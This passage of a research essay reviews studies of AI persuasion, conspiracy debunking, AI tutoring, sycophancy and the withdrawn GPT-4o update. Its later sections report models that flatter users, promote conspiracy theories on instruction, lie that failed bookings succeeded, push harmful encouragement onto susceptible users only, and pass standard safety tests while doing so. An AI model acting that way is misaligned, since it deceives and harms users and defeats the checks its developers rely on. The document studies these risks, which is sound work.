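| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

People on their own got 29.8% of the questions wrong, so they had fewer errors to fix than correct answers to lose. Claude's good advice raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, which removed about 41% of their errors. Its deceptive advice lowered their accuracy by 15.1 points, a larger change, but one that eliminated only about 22% of their correct answers. A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions found similar results, with good advice removing 34% of errors and deceptive advice eliminating 23% of correct answers.

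Truth therefore had an advantage of roughly two to one in this sense, though not necessarily because the arguments for it were better. With only two options, many wrong answers are guesses, and people change a guess more easily than an answer they know.

People also became warier of Claude. Its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but showed no clear decline when it argued for right ones. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Agreement with human persuaders did not fall in the same situation. The 60.5% figure includes both good and bad advice, so people who caught Claude misleading them may have started to reject some of its good advice too.

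In this experiment, Claude could correct a quiz taker's mistake without understanding it, because it only had to argue for the answer it had been assigned. Quiz takers could also accept that answer without understanding it.

#### Starting from the middle

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that their belief had room to move in either direction. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and talked to a language model that argued either for or against the theory. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the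 truth, but on average this gave the model no detectable advantage.

When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In some conversations it set out to promote a theory, began listing facts, and ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining 4.6-point increase suggests that a model can mislead people with mostly true statements by choosing which ones to mention.

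In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. When truth had an advantage in belief, it came mainly from how developers had trained or instructed the model, and much less from people's ability to recognise bad arguments.

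People were at least willing to be corrected afterwards. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants when the AI had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Participants' belief was then 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. Outside a laboratory, few people are told within minutes that they were misled and given a rebuttal.

### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

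Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because they didn't address each believer's own evidence. Many psychologists have thought instead that such beliefs meet a need for control or certainty, so evidence should do little to change them.

Participants described a theory they believed and what convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement. Participants rated the statement from 0 to 100, and only those who gave it at least 50 continued. The model then received their reasons and tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation that averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group discussed something unrelated.

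Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so most of them still leaned towards believing it. The researchers found no significant fading after ten days or two months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on policy opinions had mostly disappeared, but they waited at least five months to check.

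The journal *Science* has attached an expression of concern to the paper that reported these figures. According to Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, Costello and colleagues said that the paper and its analysis code had applied different screening rules, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Retraction Watch reports that, by their account, a reanalysis upholds the findings. In September 2026 they posted corrected data in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 participants in the original abstract. The new abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that persisted for two months. The more detailed figures above predate the correction.

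Experiments with new participants are more reassuring than the original researchers' reanalysis. In a 2026 experiment with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group. Most of this work shares some authors, but a separate Dutch and German team also found a reduction, reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026).

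The effect was smaller when little was known about the event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In each case, talking with the model about the conspiracy theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Almost nobody knew anything about the motives of Trump's attacker, and the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions than it did in conversations about older theories.

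Evidence was mixed on whether these conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about later events. After a second assassination attempt on Trump two months later, people who had been through the first dialogue were less likely to give conspiratorial answers about it. The Kirk dialogue made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting in Michigan a few weeks later, though it was followed by slightly lower belief in conspiracy theories in general.

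It isn't clear that more capable models are better at correcting people's errors. GPT-5.2's advantage over its control group was about 13 points, no larger than GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. Newer models may have done better with undecided people, since Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 lowered belief by 17 to 25 points, while GPT-4o lowered it by 13. Both comparisons are tentative because each is between different groups of participants.

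#### Evidence or diagnosis?

A debunker could succeed by supplying good evidence or by working out where a person's reasoning went wrong. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested several explanations for why debunking works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
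| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly made a difference. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may have smaller effects. In a second experiment, a single message written for the person had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

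The counter-evidence therefore produced the effect, but the model was using it to answer reasons the believers had already written down. For example, if someone doubted the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave, the model could answer that the flag had a rod along its top edge. Every version of the experiment gave the model these reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same evidence would have worked if the model hadn't had them.

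Generic facts seem to lower belief less than dialogues do. In the experiments on Trump and Kirk, another group read a fixed list of what was known, and the dialogues lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did. The comparison is imperfect because the list wasn't written to persuade. The result is consistent with a review of other debunking studies, covering 28,000 people and described by PsyPost, which found that examining specific details of a theory worked better than encouraging general scepticism.

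The model asked people why they believed something and rebutted their answers, but it did not diagnose their errors, because it never found out whether the reasons they gave were the real causes or what habit of thought lay behind them. Someone who learns that a rod held out the flag on the moon has lost one reason to doubt the landing, but may reason the same way about the next odd photograph. In the first 2024 experiment, belief in a list of 15 common conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points.

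#### People who reject the correction

The dialogues work better when people trust AI, but trust isn't essential. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust, but was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues also work when people think the AI is a human. People changed their minds less if they thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak.

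Suspicion of the source can weaken a correction more when the subject is political. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as biased. The researchers had told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists but let it decide what that consensus was, so someone who suspects the model of bias has a sensible reason to want to check that decision.

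### Finding the rule behind a wrong answer

Evidence alone is often not enough to correct a pupil who has learned a faulty method. If she thinks that 52 − 27 is 35, telling her that the answer is 25 corrects that one answer but doesn't change her method.

Her answer of 35 to 52 − 27 fits at least two faulty rules. She may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top, so that 7 − 2 gives 5 and 5 − 2 gives 3. Or she may borrow a ten correctly, so that 12 − 7 gives 5, but forget to take it away from the 5 in the tens column. A second subtraction problem can distinguish between these two rules.

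| Sum | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows without reducing the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 61 − 28 | 33 | 47 | 43 |
| 75 − 32 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

If she answers 47 to the second sum, she needs to learn about borrowing. If she answers 43, she already borrows, and telling her to remember to borrow would only confuse her. If she gets it right, the 35 may have been a slip. The third sum can't be used to tell which rule she follows, because it needs no borrowing, so both rules give the right answer.

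John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program called BUGGY, which represented a skill as a network of smaller procedures, any of which could be faulty (*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, 1978). They called the faults bugs, and wanted a system that could explain why a student was making a mistake, not just identify it. To diagnose a pupil, a program works out what answers each bug would produce and looks for the bug whose answers best match the pupil's.

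According to Brown and Van Lehn, BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. But a catalogue helps only with pupils who consistently follow one of its faulty rules. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, wrote that such programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

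Language models don't need a hand-made catalogue of misconceptions, and in Yeltekin's programming test Claude Opus 5 was good at naming the misconception behind a wrong answer. But each wrong answer in that test came from a single known misconception. Real pupils can have two misconceptions at once, change their method halfway through, or copy a number wrongly.

### Trials of AI tutors

The trials of AI tutors measure whether pupils learn, which is a harder test than whether the tutor can name a misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted only with human tutors, while others had help from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. On new problems from the next topic, pupils who had LearnLM's support succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared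 with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.

Success on a later topic is better evidence of learning than a corrected answer, because pupils had to apply what they had learned to problems the tutor hadn't discussed. The researchers call the trial exploratory, and a gap of 5.5 points among 165 pupils suggests only that the model was about as useful as a human tutor. Tutors praised the model for drafting questions that made pupils think. The comparison doesn't separate the value of diagnosing errors from that of explaining clearly.

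*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later. Students sat their exams without AI, and the researchers compared each class's results with those from earlier years.

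Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers gave each class equal weight and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. The lower figure would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The researchers detected no change in student participation or course ratings.

It's impossible to tell which of the 33 types of tool worked. They included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and simulated business meetings. Designing a new tool may also have led some teachers to rethink their courses, which could have raised scores without any help from the AI.

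#### Leaning on the tutor

An AI tutor can raise marks on homework while the student learns less. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students who used generic chatbots did worse, including a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and others. Li's group thinks its own result differs because the teachers knew their students and subjects. Most of the teachers also made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

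One teacher rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times to stop it from answering the discussion questions, but it kept answering them. Another noticed that fewer students came to office hours, which could mean that they needed less help or that they had stopped asking people for it.

A trial that lets students keep the AI during the final test can't detect whether they have come to depend on it. Whether that dependence matters varies with the skill. Few people are harmed by being unable to work out a square root by hand, since a calculator is nearly always available and nearly always right. A student who relies on an AI to judge whether an argument makes sense has a bigger problem, because she needs the same skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

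### How much is left to the person

These trials deal mainly with facts and school subjects. They don't show whether AI can reduce a bias in judgement, such as the tendency to underestimate the interest on Meyer's $100 loan. A good test would have people judge new loans without the AI some weeks later, and check that they hadn't simply become suspicious of all loans.

An AI could offer the borrower advice, a nudge or training. With advice, he would learn the true rate and how it was calculated, and he could still take the loan. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest that this kind of help can work openly, since telling people that the AI meant to change their minds did not detectably reduce the AI's effect on their beliefs. But the borrower would need advice again for his next loan.

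A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. For example, a comparison site could list the cheapest loan first and tick its box in advance. This takes the borrower almost no effort and could work even if he never understands interest. It also gives him the least to inspect, because he may not notice that anyone has tried to influence him. A site that earned a commission on the most expensive loan could use the same design to promote that loan instead.

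Training would teach him to work out the rate himself. It relies most on his own judgment, because he could then assess any loan, including one the AI recommended. It also takes the most effort, and reminders to think harder are a poor substitute. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of studies that predate the AI dialogues, found that prompting people to think analytically had only small effects on those beliefs. The university trial had more encouraging results, but its students were taught for a whole term.

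The choice between advising, teaching and nudging matters most when the AI system is wrong about what counts as an error. A borrower may want the more expensive loan because the cheaper lender would phone his employer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer can't tell from his choices alone whether he has made a mistake. An adviser can tell him the rate and let him weigh it against his privacy, and a teacher doesn't need to know which loan he prefers. But someone designing a nudge has to decide in advance which loan is better for him.

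If people stop checking advice, it can leave them with as little as a nudge does. This is a particular risk with a superintelligent adviser, because following it without question would usually be sensible. The quiz takers grew wary of Claude after it contradicted answers they were sure of. But people who had left most of their thinking to a superintelligent adviser would have fewer answers of their own to compare with its advice.

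## What chatbots in everyday use show about exploiting users' weaknesses

Sabour and colleagues gave a hidden aim to the assistants that steered people towards bad purchases in their experiment. But a chatbot can take advantage of people without a hidden aim. If a company trains a chatbot on what users approve of, and they approve of flattery, the chatbot will learn to flatter them, even if it has no representation of vanity or of the harm flattery can do.

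Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate their answers to make the answers look better without improving them. Such a model might praise a hopeless business plan, or abandon a correct answer because the user objected.

### How approval becomes agreement

Developers often post-train an assistant by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. A network called the reward model learns to predict these choices and scores replies accordingly. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training makes the assistant more likely to agree. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters preferred sycophantic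 replies to correct ones a significant share of the time.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because training can magnify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method just described.) In the standard mathematical account, a fully trained assistant that has to choose between agreeing and disagreeing has

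odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

where Δr is the extra score for agreeing, and β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The usual way of fitting scores gives Δr = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 58, so an assistant that used to agree half the time now agrees about 98% of the time.

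The reward model is a crude model of people. It predicts which replies raters will choose, but it doesn't have to distinguish those they like because they are true from those they like because they are pleasant. The assistant has to work out what the user thinks in order to agree, but it doesn't have to represent the user's liking for agreement as a weakness.

A company needs even less knowledge of its users to choose between finished chatbots. Like the lender testing advertisements, it can try two versions on its users and keep the more popular one without knowing why they preferred it.

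### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

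The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had already used users' approval as a reward in training, and it now treated their approval as a reason to launch anyway. It later called this decision wrong.

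Under OpenAI's written principles, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism well but doesn't prove it. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from those of the other changes.

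### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy is common, but its measured rate depends heavily on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in only 14.7%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier work by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models, though some of those changes may have been improvements. *SWAY* (2026) reports that models agree more with users who state an opinion than with users who ask a question.

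A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a person who reasons well. Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that her landlord has broken the lease. She thinks a chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. By those estimates, its agreement should make her 80% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed 95% of the time either way, its agreement isn't evidence that she is right, and she should have stayed at 60%. Her only mistake is about how often the chatbot agrees, and she can't easily discover that from one conversation.

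In an experiment described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it, possibly because the advice mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

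Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher, and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trained the next version on these ratings would reward the advice that had made participants less willing to make peace.

A sycophantic model can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people made decisions in 30 tasks, seven of which had correct answers. On those seven, chatting with an ordinary model reduced people's errors by about 0.12 standard deviations. Chatting with a more sycophantic one reduced them by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the analysis, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance. On the other 23 tasks, the ordinary model raised people's certainty by about 0.13 standard deviations and the sycophantic one by about 0.20, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because those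 tasks had no correct answers, the study could not test whether the extra certainty was justified.

### Singling out susceptible users

All of this could happen if a chatbot agreed with everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether the same kind of training could also teach a model to identify which users to manipulate. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small assistant model that had already had safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models.

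| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Encourage the user |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user's political question reveals an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

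In these tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic, so that only 2% approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to the rest.

Suppose a chatbot in training gains one point for encouraging a susceptible user, loses one point for encouraging anyone else, and gets nothing for ordinary advice. Among 100 users, two of them susceptible, it scores −96 if it encourages everyone, 0 if it encourages nobody, and 2 if it encourages only the two susceptible users. Training therefore favours telling susceptible users apart from the rest.

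A chatbot that does this has, in a sense, learned to model people, because it responds to signs of who will approve. It can therefore begin exploiting a weakness without representing it, and the reward can then produce that representation. The researchers included hints in the user descriptions, such as that a user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on stating these traits outright.

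The model's written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They got clearer evidence of what the model was doing by varying the character traits of an otherwise identical user and comparing the replies. Ordinary chat logs don't allow this comparison because they don't show what the chatbot would have told somebody else. They therefore can't establish whether a chatbot that harmed someone had any model of that person.

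The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They argue that these limitations matter less than they seem to, since a small minority of users who reward bad advice would be enough to teach a model to give it. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A superintelligent system trained on user approval might find much subtler signs that a user is susceptible, including some that its developers would not think to look for.

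### Review summaries that sell by accident

A system can also influence people when nobody has trained it to win their approval. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product 52% of the time after reading a review and 84% after reading a summary.

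In the study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read a chatbot's summary of a product review were 32 percentage points more likely to say they would buy the product than people who read the original review. That is an increase of about 60%, not 32% as the piece says. But the researchers chose examples in which the summary had greatly changed the review's tone. They told peer reviewers that the original reviews were neutral or negative and the summaries had wrongly made them positive.

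Such summaries are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives enough detail to work out how often summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews changed the tone in each direction.

| Model | More positive than the review | More negative than the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
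| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as in the shopping experiment. These rates are uncertain because the researchers used another model to label the tone, and its labels matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries independently, it would report a change in up to about 15% of pairs whose tone hadn't changed. But it would probably often make the same mistake about a review and its summary, which would lower that figure.

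The experiment shows that a summary with the wrong tone can change what people say they would buy, even though the model had only summarised a review and had no goal of selling anything. It doesn't show that AI summaries increase sales overall. The study also didn't compare the model with human summarisers, who might have made similar mistakes.

A shop could turn these accidents into exploitation by testing several summarisers and keeping the one that led to the most sales. Perhaps without noticing, it would be selecting for misleading praise, much as the researchers did when they picked their examples. Dishonest sellers may already benefit from a different accident. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews, because the summaries are based on common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble one another.

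### Reports of delusions

In the most serious reports, people developed delusions, or became more convinced of them, during long conversations with a chatbot. Kashmir Hill's New York Times article about people who had "spiralled" after talking to ChatGPT prompted Georgetown Law's brief.

A case report with a full transcript can show what a person believed, what the chatbot replied, and in what order, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone in the early stages of a psychotic illness may withdraw from friends, stop sleeping and spend whole nights typing to a chatbot, so the illness could cause the conversations. Drug use could contribute to both the illness and the conversations. The chatbot could still make matters worse by agreeing with ideas that a friend would have questioned.

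Some chatbot users would become psychotic even if chatbots had no effect. If one person in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, 500 million users would include 100,000 such people. Many of them would have recent chats about their delusions. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why researchers can't tell from a collection of cases how common the harm is, or whether chatbots increase the total number of psychotic episodes.

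Chat logs give more detail but have a similar problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in logs from people who had suffered psychological harm. But if chatbots flatter most of their users, logs from people who came to no harm would contain many such messages too. Comparing the two groups would be more informative, especially if researchers could match people by their earlier mental health and how much they used the chatbot. The GPT-4o update was available for only a few days, which limits its use as a natural experiment.

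### What developers have tried

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. It also promised changes to training and to ChatGPT's standing instructions. Its account includes no figures for how sycophantic the update was or how much the changes helped.

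*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because people's choices between replies don't separate better answers from more agreeable ones. Even if that is right, developers can use other signals, and OpenAI's main reward signal apparently restrained sycophancy before the update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a change to training that would stop the model from becoming more agreeable, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to what the usual training would produce.

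Fixing one problem can make another worse. The earlier version of the review-summary paper tested 18 methods, including one that made negative words less likely. For Llama 3 8B, this method reduced changes of tone only from 14.5% to 13.6% and raised the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%.

Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filtering often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy chats, even at 75% of the training data.

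The safety training improved the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on those tests before and after it learned to target those users, so a developer who relied on the tests would have had no reason to withhold the model.
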